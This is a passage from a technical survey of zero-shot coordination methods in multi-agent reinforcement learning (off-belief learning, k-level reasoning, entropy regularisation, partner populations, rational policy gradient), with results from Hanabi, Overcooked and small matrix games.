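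In the cat-and-dog game, further levels should add nothing. A level-1 Alice chooses between "on" and "off" in the same way for both pets, so a level-2 Bob still learns nothing from the light. But in Hu and colleagues' version of the game, the higher levels began to differ between runs. They attribute this to poor estimates of rare situations, with errors that grow at each further level. They suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation.

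Their Hanabi scores from 2021, averaged over five runs, are now mainly of historical interest. The last column shows scores with an agent trained to imitate human players:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
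| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 score shows how well a team can do with grounded information alone. These agents knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played. Three further levels recovered almost all the points the agents had lost by ignoring conventions, and the gap between self-play and cross-play scores stayed small. Forkel and colleagues have since reached 24.30 in cross-play with their own version at level 6, slightly below the score they obtained with entropy regularisation.

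### How k-level reasoning differs

K-level reasoning is an older idea from behavioural game theory, and it also starts from a random policy. A level-1 agent learns a best response to a random partner, a level-2 agent learns a best response to level 1, and so on. The difference from off-belief learning is in what the agent assumes about the future:

| Method | Level $k$ assumes past actions came from | Level $k$ expects future actions from |
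|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | Level $k-1$ | Level $k$ |
| K-level reasoning | Level $k-1$ | Level $k-1$ |

In the cat-and-dog game, a random Bob picks each of his three options equally often, so his turn is worth $(10 - 10 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ on average, whatever Alice shows him. Revealing the pet deducts 3, which would leave her with about −2.67, so a level-1 Alice ends the game. A level-2 Alice could do better, because a level-1 Bob guesses correctly when he sees the pet. But a level-2 Bob trains with an Alice who always ends the game, so he never practises guessing. Hu and colleagues tested a related method, cognitive hierarchies, in which each level trains with a mixture of all the levels below. Their agents went from ending the game to using arbitrary signals, and never learned to reveal the pet.

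The same problem slows learning in Hanabi, where a player gains little by giving hints to a partner who moves at random. In Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, level-1 agents scored only about 4 points. The scores rose with each level, but how well the agents worked with strangers depended on how the developer scheduled the training. The usual way is to finish and freeze each level before starting the next. Cui and colleagues also trained all five levels at the same time, with the levels regularly exchanging their latest versions. At level 5, the results were:

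| Training | Cross-play at level 5 | With level 4 from the same run | With level 4 from another run | Games lost through a third mistake with the other run's level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 17.17 | 22.77 | 17.04 | 19.8% |
| All levels together | 22.14 | 23.47 | 23.16 | 0.6% |

An agent that trains with a frozen partner can adapt to that partner's accidental habits, and each higher level builds on them. When all levels train together, the partner keeps changing and behaves more randomly at first, so the agent sees more situations and has less chance to learn a private code. Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent as a best response to a mixture of all the levels, mostly the highest two. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with a human imitator, compared with 23.76 and 16.00 for off-belief learning.

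K-level reasoning is therefore a reasonable alternative for a developer without a simulator that can start from arbitrary states, though its guarantee is weaker. In principle, the random starting policy determines where the hierarchy ends, but the results for frozen levels show how far actual training can depart from this.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar games

Off-belief learning can also fail in unfamiliar situations, because its belief model is trained on games played by the base policy but then used to interpret games played by the new policy. The mismatch is greatest at level 1. Random players score almost nothing in Hanabi and lose quickly, while level-1 players score about 20 in much longer games. The belief model wasn't trained on such games and may predict hands that the hints have already ruled out. The theorem about a single result assumes correct beliefs, so developers can no longer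 rely on it.

The belief model cannot simply learn from the new policy's games, because it would then pick up that policy's conventions. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, use both policies:

1. The new policy plays a real game, which produces the kind of history that the belief model will later have to interpret.
2. At each turn, the program draws the hidden cards from the current belief model.
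3. In this imagined game, the old policy chooses the next action. The program stores the resulting history and hidden cards as a training example.
4. The real game continues with the new policy's action.

The new policy thus determines which situations arise, and each action is interpreted as if the old policy had chosen it. About half of the training games use this procedure and the rest use the original one.

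The main test was a harder version of Hanabi that ends at the second mistake. In one variant, the program did not reject impossible hands. The original belief model then produced a possible hand at only 83% of steps, and level-1 agents scored 16.71 in cross-play. The new procedure raised these figures to more than 99.5% and to 21.15. This variant exaggerates the benefit, because Hanabi programs normally filter out impossible hands. With the filter, the new procedure raised the level-1 score only from 20.17 to 21.05.

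Cui and colleagues also broadened the policy's training by having it play with agents from neighbouring levels. In standard Hanabi, the original method's cross-play score peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5. With broader training for both the policy and the belief model, the score kept rising and reached 24.30. They describe both procedures as heuristics that do not converge to the exact solution.

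### What developers must agree on

The theorem gives one result for each base policy, so developers must agree on the base policy. Even a small difference between base policies can make their agents incompatible. Suppose that one developer's base policy turns on the light 30% of the time for a cat and 20% for a dog, and leaves it off 20% of the time for a cat and 30% for a dog. When the light is on, Bob believes that the pet is a cat with probability $0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6$. Guessing "cat" then has an expected reward of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, which is more than he gets by ending the game. Alice expects this guess, so she always turns on the light for a cat and leaves it off for a dog, which turns a slight bias in the base policy into a complete code. If another developer's base policy has the opposite bias, the two developers' agents score −10 together.

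The choice of base policy matters less if the developers agree that it should ignore private information. Hu and colleagues prove that every base policy that ignores what a player privately sees leads to the same grounded beliefs, and so to an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero. A base policy that turns on the light 70% of the time for either pet works as well as one that chooses evenly. Developers can therefore agree that past actions carry no private information instead of exchanging a particular policy, which is much less arbitrary than agreeing on a shared random network for breaking ties.

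Developers also have to choose the number of levels. Fukushima and Puphal paired five separately trained level-1 agents with five level-5 agents. These pairs averaged 18.6, below the 21.1 that level-1 agents scored with copies of themselves. The level-5 agents kept playing cards as soon as their partners had hinted the colour, although level-1 agents do not hint a colour to get a card played. In one of these pairings, 13.3% of those plays failed, compared with 0.8% when level 5 played with itself. Pairs from different levels between 2 and 5 did much better, averaging 22.8 to 23.8. In Hanabi, then, developers mainly have to agree on whether to go beyond level 1. But these agents came from one published collection. Wolski and colleagues found an encouraging result for separately written versions of other-play, and they leave open whether it also holds for off-belief learning.

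For games with simultaneous moves, Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first until the second player has moved. This requires one more agreement, on the order, which can affect the result. The result can also be poor. In the lever game, the second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, so a lever worth 1 has an expected value of 0.1 and the lever worth 0.9 has an expected value of 0.09. At a low temperature, the second player chooses evenly among the nine better levers, and the first player expects this and does the same. They therefore do no better than self-play agents from separate runs. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because every later level starts from the same even choice.

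### What agents lose by ignoring conventions

If Bob knows Alice's code, she loses 3 points unnecessarily by revealing the pet. With a stranger, the code is worth 0 points on average and revealing the pet is worth 7, so revealing it is much better. In Hanabi, the agents can also recover useful conventions at higher levels, but only those that develop from grounded play.

People use at least one convention that the higher levels have not learned. Players on a popular Hanabi website teach one another the finesse, in which whoever receives a hint about one card plays another from an agreed position in the hand. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played a card that nobody had hinted, immediately after a colour hint about another card. Based on literal information alone, about 70% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays. One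 explanation Fukushima and Puphal offer is that each level interprets a hint as the level below would have meant it, so a hierarchy that starts from random play may never develop this use. Off-belief learning still played fairly well with human-like partners without the convention. In the challenge described earlier, it came closer than any other method tested to the human proxies' own score.

Off-belief learning also does not teach agents to form conventions with a new partner during a game. In the two-stage lever game, two players who have just matched could repeat their choice. A player trained with this method who moves second in the second round still assumes the other player is choosing at random, so it has no reason to repeat. Hu and colleagues recognise that people commonly adapt to each other this way and conclude that agents will need fundamentally new methods to do so.

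## Making separate training runs converge on one policy

Off-belief learning leads separate runs to the same policy, but it requires a belief model and a simulator that the developer can set to any state. Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary self-play can often do the same if the developer raises one training setting, the entropy coefficient.

### A bonus for random choices

Entropy measures how random an agent's choice of action is. After history $\tau^i$, it is

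$$\text{Ent}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid \tau^i)\big) = -\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid \tau^i) \log \pi_i(a \mid \tau^i)$$

An agent that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among its actions has the highest entropy possible. Policy-gradient methods train an agent by repeatedly changing its policy a little in the direction that raises the expected return fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla J(\pi)$. Many of these methods also push the policy toward higher entropy, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. This is entropy regularisation, and the direction of change becomes

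$$\nabla J(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i \nabla\, \text{Ent}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid \tau^i_t)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

The randomness can also help agents work with partners they did not train with. Cui and colleagues point out that, in k-level reasoning, an agent with a more random partner encounters more situations and has less chance to learn a private code.

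### The theorem and its erratum

Forkel and colleagues prove a result for policies stored as a table, with a separate adjustable number for each action in each history. In every Dec-POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations and a finite horizon, there is a threshold for $\alpha$. For any coefficient above it:

- exactly one joint policy makes the direction of change zero, so training can come to rest only there;
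- training reaches this policy from every starting point;
- the policy is symmetry-equivariant.

The proof starts from the case in which the reward has no weight. Only the entropy bonus then matters, so training always ends at the policy that gives every available action equal probability. When $\alpha$ is very large, the reward has a small weight compared with the bonus, which moves this resting point slightly but does not create another. Equivariance follows because a symmetry changes neither the return nor the entropy of a policy. The relabelled versions of a resting point must therefore also be resting points, and since there is only one, they are all the same policy.

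The theorem describes an idealised form of training, the exact policy gradient flow, in which the policy changes continuously and follows the exact gradient. A real program takes steps of finite size and estimates the gradient from a sample of games. Forkel and colleagues originally claimed convergence for such noisy steps as well, but an erratum reduces that claim to a conjecture. The theorem also does not cover neural networks. It gives developers no practical way to calculate the threshold, so they have to find it by experiment.

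### A game with a threshold near 1.1

Forkel and colleagues use a three-action game in which matching on the first or second action earns 2, a clash between those two earns −2, and the third action from either player earns 1. They place the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, and a short calculation is consistent with that range.

Suppose the partner chooses the three actions with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$. The agent's expected rewards are

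$$Q(1) = 2p - 2q + r, \qquad Q(2) = 2q - 2p + r, \qquad Q(3) = 1$$

At a resting point, the agent chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 1.2 and both players treat the first two actions alike, each player chooses the first action with probability 0.28, the second with probability 0.28, and the third with probability 0.44.

Now let the partner lean slightly toward the first action, so that $p - q$ is a small number $d$. The first action becomes better than the second by $4d$, and the agent's own lean in response is about

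$$\frac{4 \times 0.28}{1.2}\, d \approx 0.93\, d$$

This is smaller than the partner's lean, so the bias dies out. If $\alpha$ is 1.0, the response is about $1.08\,d$, and the bias grows. Training then ends with probabilities of about 0.48, 0.11 and 0.41, or with the first two swapped, depending on random variation in the run. The boundary between the two cases is at an $\alpha$ of about 1.1.

Agents trained above the threshold are compatible but still act randomly. With a coefficient of 1.2, both players avoid the third action in about 31% of games, and their average reward in those games is 0. They get 1 in all the others, so their overall average is 0.69. The developer can recover the lost reward after training by making each agent always take its most likely action, which Forkel and colleagues call greedification. In this game, that is the third action, and the average reward rises to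 1 with any partner from another run.

Greedification does not fix a policy trained below the threshold. At 1.0, the most likely action is the first in some runs and the second in others, so the greedy agents score 2 or −2 depending on their partner.

### Results in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO (IPPO), a standard policy-gradient method in which each agent learns from its own observations. In two-player Hanabi with a coefficient of 0.01, the agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play after greedification. With a coefficient of 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45, which nearly closed the gap with almost no loss in self-play. In the four-player game, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

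The table gives self-play and cross-play scores for IPPO with two kinds of network and for Forkel and colleagues' own version of off-belief learning. The split network processes public and private information separately, as the network for off-belief learning does. The coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five.

| Players | IPPO, ordinary network | IPPO, split network | Off-belief learning, highest level trained |
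|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.35 / 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.48 / 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 | not trained |
| 5 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 | not trained |

With the split network, IPPO did slightly better than off-belief learning in both comparisons and was much simpler to train. Each IPPO run took 10 billion game steps. Off-belief learning took 10 billion for level 1 and 5 billion for each later level, or 35 billion in total for the two-player agents at level 6. It also needed belief models.

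Each IPPO score for two to four players comes from only four training runs, and the five-player scores come from five. To avoid choosing a coefficient of 0.05 because of a few lucky runs, Forkel and colleagues picked it from one set of runs and then trained new agents for the table. Even so, if one run in ten learned an incompatible convention, a set of four runs would miss it about two-thirds of the time. Small samples also make the gap at low coefficients hard to measure. Another set of four two-player runs at 0.01 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, against 15.45 in the main comparison.

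### A biased critic can undo the effect

A high entropy coefficient was not enough by itself. IPPO evaluates an action using both the rewards that followed and the estimates of a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the weight given to each. When $\lambda$ is 1, IPPO uses only the actual rewards, which vary a lot from game to game. Lowering $\lambda$ gives more weight to the critic's estimates, which vary less but may be consistently too high or too low.

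If the critic happens to overrate red hints, for example, it teaches the agent to treat red differently from blue. The theorem assumes an exact gradient and so excludes this kind of error. Average cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi depended strongly on both settings:

| $\lambda$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.58 | 7.94 | 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 14.36 | 16.18 | 24.32 |
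| 0.9 | 22.78 | 24.48 | 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 22.59 | 24.23 | 14.99 |
| 1.0 | 23.14 | 14.96 | 10.07 |

In the rows for 0.5 and 0.8, every self-play average was above 24, so a developer who checked only self-play would have noticed nothing wrong. The low scores at the bottom right instead came from agents that had not learned the game well, so their self-play scores were just as low.

The type of network also matters. Agents without memory had much worse cross-play scores than agents with memory, because they see only the latest observation and their partner's last action. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such agents must rely on very specialised conventions to communicate enough information.

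### Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues also varied the coefficient in the five standard Overcooked layouts. As it rose, self-play and cross-play scores converged, and greedification then raised both. This confirms that the method works outside Hanabi, but it is weaker evidence about conventions. Gessler and colleagues had found that unfamiliar states cause much of the coordination failure in Overcooked, and partners that act more randomly expose an agent to more states. The scores could therefore have converged because the agents had seen more states, with little change in their conventions.

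### When randomness makes cooperation too risky

In the cat-and-dog game, coefficients of 8.1 to 8.5 lead Alice to reveal the pet if the penalty for revealing it is 3 points, but to end the game for 1 point if the penalty is 8. She ends the game because Bob is unreliable during training. With a coefficient of 8.1, a Bob who has seen the pet guesses correctly about 71% of the time, guesses wrongly 6% of the time and otherwise ends the game, so his turn is worth about 6.7 points. Subtracting the penalty leaves Alice with 3.7 points in the first case and −1.3 in the second. Bob makes few enough mistakes to justify an 8-point penalty only if the coefficient is below about 4. But separate runs already develop opposite codes with the light when the coefficient is below about 8, so no coefficient gives the right policy when the penalty is 8. Greedification comes too late to help, because it removes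 Bob's mistakes only after Alice has learned not to reveal the pet.

Forkel and colleagues expect the method to work when the best equivariant policy is almost as good as the best policy overall, since the agents then have little to gain from an arbitrary code. If arbitrary codes perform much better than the best equivariant policy, suppressing them takes a high coefficient, which may make the agents too random to find a good alternative.

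Yokai may be such a game, since the gap in its nine-card version closed only once the agents were too random to learn. Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.08, with 12 seeds for each, and a gap remained. They also point out that one misplaced hint can make a game unwinnable. An agent that expects such errors from its partner has good reason not to end the game early.

However, more entropy does not always harm self-play in Yokai. Wolski and colleagues' other-play agents got better self-play scores there with an entropy coefficient of 0.05 than with 0.01, for all three network types they tried.

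### When the safe choice looks worse

Randomness can also keep agents from choosing an option that strangers could coordinate on. Forkel and colleagues give a game in which two players get 3 for both choosing the first action, 3 for both choosing the second, 2 for both choosing the third, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should choose the third. But when the partner chooses almost evenly, the first two actions have a higher expected reward, so each agent prefers them to the third and is indifferent between them. After greedification, the agents match half the time and average 1.5, whereas other-play would give them 2.

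The same thing happens in the lever game. If the partner pulls all ten levers with nearly equal probability, a lever worth 1 has a higher expected reward than the one worth 0.9. Lowering the coefficient toward the threshold doesn't change this order. Before the 0.9 lever could become the most likely choice, the partner would have to pull all ten equally often at some coefficient, and at that point the 0.9 lever is still the worse choice. The agents therefore choose evenly among the nine levers worth 1 and match 1/9 of the time.

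In the two-stage lever game, other-play can end at either "repeat after a match" or "switch after a match". Training above the threshold has only one result, so separate runs cannot clash in this way, but the theorem also implies that this result is worse than either policy. Exchanging the two levers only in the second round after a match changes neither the return nor the entropy. By the argument used for equivariance, the single resting point must therefore treat the levers alike even after a match. The players choose at random in both rounds and average 0, whereas agents whose developers had agreed on "repeat" would average 0.5. Harsanyi and Selten's theory treats the levers as interchangeable in the same way.

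### Whether developers must agree on the coefficient

For each of three network designs, Forkel and colleagues trained four two-player Hanabi agents at each of ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10, then paired all 40 agents with one another. Agents trained with different coefficients worked together almost perfectly once both coefficients were high enough. Developers of such agents would therefore only need to agree to use a high enough coefficient.

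A developer can look for a suitable coefficient on its own by training several runs at each value and comparing their cross-play scores. Another firm's coefficient may not work, because the coefficient matters only relative to the size of the rewards. If one firm's program doubles all the rewards, its threshold doubles too.

Agents trained with two different coefficients above the threshold can still behave differently. In the cat-and-dog game where revealing the pet reduces the reward by 3, a calculation like the one above shows that Alice stops revealing it once the coefficient exceeds about 17, because Bob is then too random to guess well. The agents remain compatible, since Bob responds correctly to a reveal when trained with either coefficient, but a team whose Alice was trained with a coefficient of 20 scores 1 instead of 7.

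The Hanabi test also used one program and a single value of $\lambda$. Cross-play depended so much on $\lambda$ that developers might have to share advice about the critic too. Wolski and colleagues tested differently written programs that varied in $\lambda$ and other details. Their test is somewhat encouraging, but all their agents used other-play.

### Whether cross-play needs specialised algorithms

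Researchers developed other-play and off-belief learning largely because ordinary self-play had poor cross-play scores in Hanabi. Those scores are no longer good evidence that developers need a special algorithm, because a standard method with a higher entropy coefficient and a suitable $\lambda$ now gets higher cross-play scores between seeds than either of the two, without a list of symmetries or a belief model. Comparisons that trained the self-play baseline with only a single, low entropy coefficient probably exaggerated the benefit of the specialised methods.

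However, the argument that plain self-play pursues the wrong objective still holds. A large entropy bonus changes the objective, and developers have to agree to use it, just as they would with other-play. Other-play also succeeds in the lever game and in the cat-and-dog game with a cost of 8, where the entropy bonus fails. A developer could try the higher entropy coefficient first, since it only requires changing a setting, and turn to a specialised method if the gap remains or closes only because the agents have become bad at the task.

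*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* includes IPPO with high entropy among its baselines. In the game where two agents must pick the same one of five cards, the gap did not close at entropy coefficients up to 100,000, and the results in foraging and OvercookedV2 were mixed. Even if the runs converged perfectly, the agents would still choose among the cards at random. Such high coefficients make the five cards almost equally likely, so if the agents then take the most likely one, tiny accidental differences between runs may determine which card that is.

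## Training toward a range of possible partners

A high entropy coefficient, like other-play and off-belief learning, works best if the partner's developer uses it too. A developer with no such agreement can instead estimate which policies a partner might follow and how likely each one is, and train an agent that does well on average. If $P$ is this distribution over partner policies, the training target is a best response to $P$:

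$$\pi_1^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2 \sim P}\big[J(\pi_1, \pi_2)\big]$$

This is the usual goal in ad hoc teamwork, which, unlike ZSC, assumes no agreement with the partner's developer. Some researchers define the terms differently. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses "ZSC" when the partners come from other runs of the same algorithm and "ad hoc teamplay" when they come from different algorithms. Many methods that train with simulated partners are also called ZSC, although the developer picks those partners on its own.

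A policy depends on the agent's history, so a best response can include finding out who the partner is. If the lever game lasted several rounds and each partner always pulled its own favorite lever, the agent should copy its partner from the second round on. With only one round, the agent has to choose a lever before it has seen its partner play.

### How the best lever depends on other developers

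Suppose that a share $q$ of possible partners pull the 0.9 lever, perhaps because their developers used other-play. The rest come from self-play and spread evenly over the nine levers worth 1. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns $0.9q$ on average, and one that pulls any particular lever worth 1 earns $(1-q)/9$. The 0.9 lever is the better choice if

$$0.9q > \frac{1-q}{9} \iff 8.1q > 1-q \iff q > \frac{1}{9.1} \approx 0.11$$

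The developer should therefore choose the 0.9 lever even if 88% of the possible partners come from self-play, because those partners are divided among the other nine levers. But if only 5% of partners pull the 0.9 lever, choosing it earns an average of 0.045, while choosing any one of the others earns about 0.106.

In a large group of developers, each one that switches to the 0.9 lever raises $q$ a little. Once $q$ is above 0.11, every other developer also has a reason to switch, and they can all end up earning 0.9. When $q$ is below 0.11, a developer that switches alone earns less, so the group can keep earning 0.11 indefinitely. The right target for one developer therefore depends on how the others train.

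The calculation assumes that self-play partners are spread evenly across the nine levers, but a small simulated sample rarely is. If a developer runs self-play 30 times, some lever will come up most often by chance, and the best response to that sample is to pull it. Another developer's 30 runs will probably favour a different lever. Thousands of runs would leave the nine levers almost tied. Either way, two developers who both train best responses to self-play partners match only about 1/9 of the time. They can do better in longer games, where their agents have time to adapt.

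### Populations of simulated partners

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets its partners from ordinary self-play. The developer trains several agents with different seeds, saves each one at several points during training, and then trains a new agent with partners drawn at random from these saved versions. The objective is the best-response formula above, with the saved versions as $P$. The early versions represent clumsy partners, and the late ones represent skilled partners with different habits. Lucas and Allen object that the method needs a varied population but has no way to measure or ensure variety. For example, agents trained with ten different seeds may all have learned to walk clockwise around the kitchen.

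Trajectory diversity, also from 2021, addresses this directly. A trajectory is the record of a whole episode. The developer trains a population by self-play, with an extra term in the objective that rewards members for being as different from each other as possible, and then trains a best response to all of them. Lucas and Allen point out that the method's inventors had to change the rules of Hanabi because the full game would have taken too much computation.

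Maximum-entropy population training (2023) uses a simpler measure. Let $\bar\pi$ be the population's average policy, which gives each action the mean of the probabilities that the members give it. Each member maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\, \text{Ent}(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

If one member always goes left and another always goes right, each has an entropy of zero, but their average policy has the highest entropy possible for two actions. Two members that each choose left or right with equal probability have the same average policy, so they get the same bonus even though they don't differ from each other.

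Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method from 2022, produces many styles from one network. Before each game, the program draws a number $z$ and shows it to only one of the two players, the specialiser. The other player, the accommodator, has an extra network $q_\psi$ that tries to guess $z$ from what the accommodator observes, $o$. Both players receive

$$R_{\text{AP}} = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \log q_\psi(z \mid o)$$

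The specialiser therefore has to play differently for each number while still scoring well, and the accommodator has to work with every style. The developer deploys only the accommodator.

Any-Play came first in Lucas and Allen's test with agents from other algorithms, but the same base method without it averaged only 1.1 points less. The number of styles can also matter a lot. In their version of the cat-and-dog game, all ten separately trained pairs worked together when there were four styles, but some pairs clashed with two, three, five or six. Alice had exactly four actions, so with four styles she used her action to signal the style and revealed nothing about the pet through the light. Bob then learned to guess only after he had seen the pet. The number of styles mattered less in Hanabi, where several values between 8 and 64 worked well.

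### Whether simulated partners resemble real ones

All these methods assume that an agent does better with a stranger who resembles its training partners. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested this in Hanabi. They let an agent play with an unfamiliar partner and, at each of the partner's turns, checked whether the agent's training partner would have chosen the same action. The similarity is the share of turns on which the two agree:

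$$S = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{test}}(\tau) = \pi_{\text{train}}(\tau)\}\big]$$

In one study, researchers trained ten agents with each of three self-play algorithms, then ran 10,000 games for each of the 900 possible pairings. For all three algorithms, scores rose almost linearly with the similarity between partners, with correlations of 0.874 to 0.905.

This supports the assumption well, with some reservations. The 900 combinations come from only 30 agents, and 30 of the combinations pair an agent with itself, which guarantees perfect similarity. Poor play may also partly cause low similarity, because a game that has gone wrong reaches odd positions in which any two agents are likely to disagree. Each agent had trained with a single partner, so the result is weak evidence about how far an agent trained with many partners can depart from them. Developers would also need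 access to the real partner to calculate the similarity before deployment.

Yu and colleagues accept that a developer can hardly make its training partners more similar to unknown agents. They instead make the agent less sensitive to differences, by replacing 20% of the partner's actions with random ones during the last fifth of training. The average Hanabi scores changed as follows:

| Base method | Other runs of the same method, before → after | Other methods, before → after |
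|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 13.55 → 15.72 | 12.39 → 13.25 |
| Value decomposition | 7.70 → 11.38 | 9.97 → 12.14 |
| Simplified action decoder | 14.12 → 14.70 | 11.32 → 13.19 |

Five of the six improvements are larger than the standard errors. Replacing actions with random ones helped more than replacing them with the worst or second-best alternative. Random actions do not resemble anyone's convention, so some of the improvement may come from exposure to unfamiliar states.

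The human proxies described earlier give a more direct test. An agent trained as a best response to a model that imitates human games scored nearly twice as much with these proxies as a plain self-play agent did, so training with realistic partners helped a lot. But off-belief learning scored even higher, and it used no human data.

### Partners that differ only because they play badly

A developer can force a population to be varied by rewarding pairs for playing well among themselves and badly with other pairs. This approach, adversarial diversity, has an unwelcome side effect, which Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate with a small game. One player chooses A or B, the other chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff:

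| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two good and genuinely different pairs are A with C and B with E. Each earns 1, and if they exchange partners they earn 0. The objective adds up the two self-play scores and subtracts $\lambda$ times the two cross-play scores, so these pairs are worth $1 + 1 - \lambda(0 + 0) = 2$. Now let the player who chose C choose D instead. The pairs are then worth

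$$0.9 + 1 - \lambda(0 - 1) = 1.9 + \lambda$$

This is more than 2 whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.1. But D is worse than C whatever the partner does, so nobody who wants a high score would choose it. The pair counts as different because it sabotages its own score, and an agent that trains with such partners prepares for behaviour it is unlikely to meet.

Earlier researchers tried to prevent sabotage by making it hard for agents to tell whether they were playing with their own partner or somebody else's. In this game, the players choose once and observe nothing, so they already cannot tell, yet sabotage is still rewarded. Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy in the population to be a best response to at least one possible partner. C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B, but D is ruled out because it is not a best response to anything.

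They approximate this requirement with a training method called rational policy gradient:

1. Each agent gets a training partner of its own, called a manipulator.
2. The agent takes a learning step that raises its score with its manipulator. It is never rewarded for a low score.
3. The program lets the updated agents play with one another and measures how well they meet the adversarial objective, such as a high self-play score and a low cross-play score.
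4. Each manipulator changes its policy so that its agent's next learning step will serve that objective better. To find the right change, the program calculates how the manipulator's behaviour affected the agent's learning.
5. After training, the developer discards the manipulators.

A small part of each agent's training is with the other agents, so that it does not fail with them merely because they are unfamiliar. The results in the Overcooked layout Cramped Room were:

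| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi, an earlier remedy for sabotage | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

The agents in the first two rows stood in front of the plates so that an unfamiliar partner could not finish a dish. Their low cross-play scores come from this blocking, not from clashing conventions. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine diversity.

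However, they also used the method to search for a sensible partner that would expose a weakness in a finished self-play agent, and found one in the same kitchen. The self-play agent scored 240 with its own partner and 4.6 with the new one. It relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the new partner moved the other way. Separate self-play runs may well share a habit like this, in which case ordinary cross-play would not reveal it. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents in this layout lost almost no score when they changed partners.

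The new populations also made agents more adaptable. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, one cook passes onions across a counter to the other. Agents trained with rational policy gradient could pick up onions from a partner trained by any of the methods tested. Self-play agents trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 could not work at all with those trained with 0.05, even though the 0.05 agents worked well with one another. In two kitchens that were more complicated, the new agents had higher cross-play scores than self-play agents but still failed with some partners.

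Some versions of the method leave agents vulnerable to some partners. In a game where two agents earn 1 if they have collected coins of the same colour, Lauffer and colleagues searched for partners that another agent could do well with but the tested agent could not. With these partners, a self-play agent's score fell from 0.98 to 0.16, and the score of an agent from the diverse population fell from 0.98 to 0.25. An agent that faced this kind of search throughout training scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 in the test.

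The method is slow. Adversarial diversity with two pairs takes about twice as long as self-play, and adding the manipulators makes it about three times slower again. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the agents converge to best responses. The requirement also doesn't help a developer identify likely partners, since pulling any lever in the lever game is a best response to a partner who pulls the same one. It may even exclude realistic partners. A beginner who often drops the onions is not playing a best response to anyone, but an agent that works with people will meet beginners. The early versions in fictitious co-play are clumsy, but they at least represent partners who are trying to do the task.

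### Varying the task instead of the partner

A population is useful for only one task. If the kitchen changes, the developer has to train new partners and then a new best response. Jha and colleagues drop the population and train one policy by self-play on a very large number of tasks. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the distribution of tasks and $J_m$ as the return in task $m$, their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[J_m(\pi, \pi)\big]$$

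In cross-environment cooperation, an agent faces a new arrangement of the task in every episode and can learn to work with strangers without meeting any during training. The idea is that a convention such as "red goes up and blue goes down" depends on the details of one task, so the agent cannot rely on it and has to learn something more general, such as going to the goal that its partner is not approaching.

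Their smallest test puts two agents on an open grid with two goals and rewards them for every step they occupy different goals. Self-play agents trained on one fixed arrangement did poorly with unfamiliar partners even in that arrangement. Agents trained by fictitious co-play did better there but failed when the goals or starting positions moved. The cross-environment agents trained on random arrangements that did not include the fixed one. When tested on the fixed arrangement with unfamiliar partners, they scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an ideal partner.

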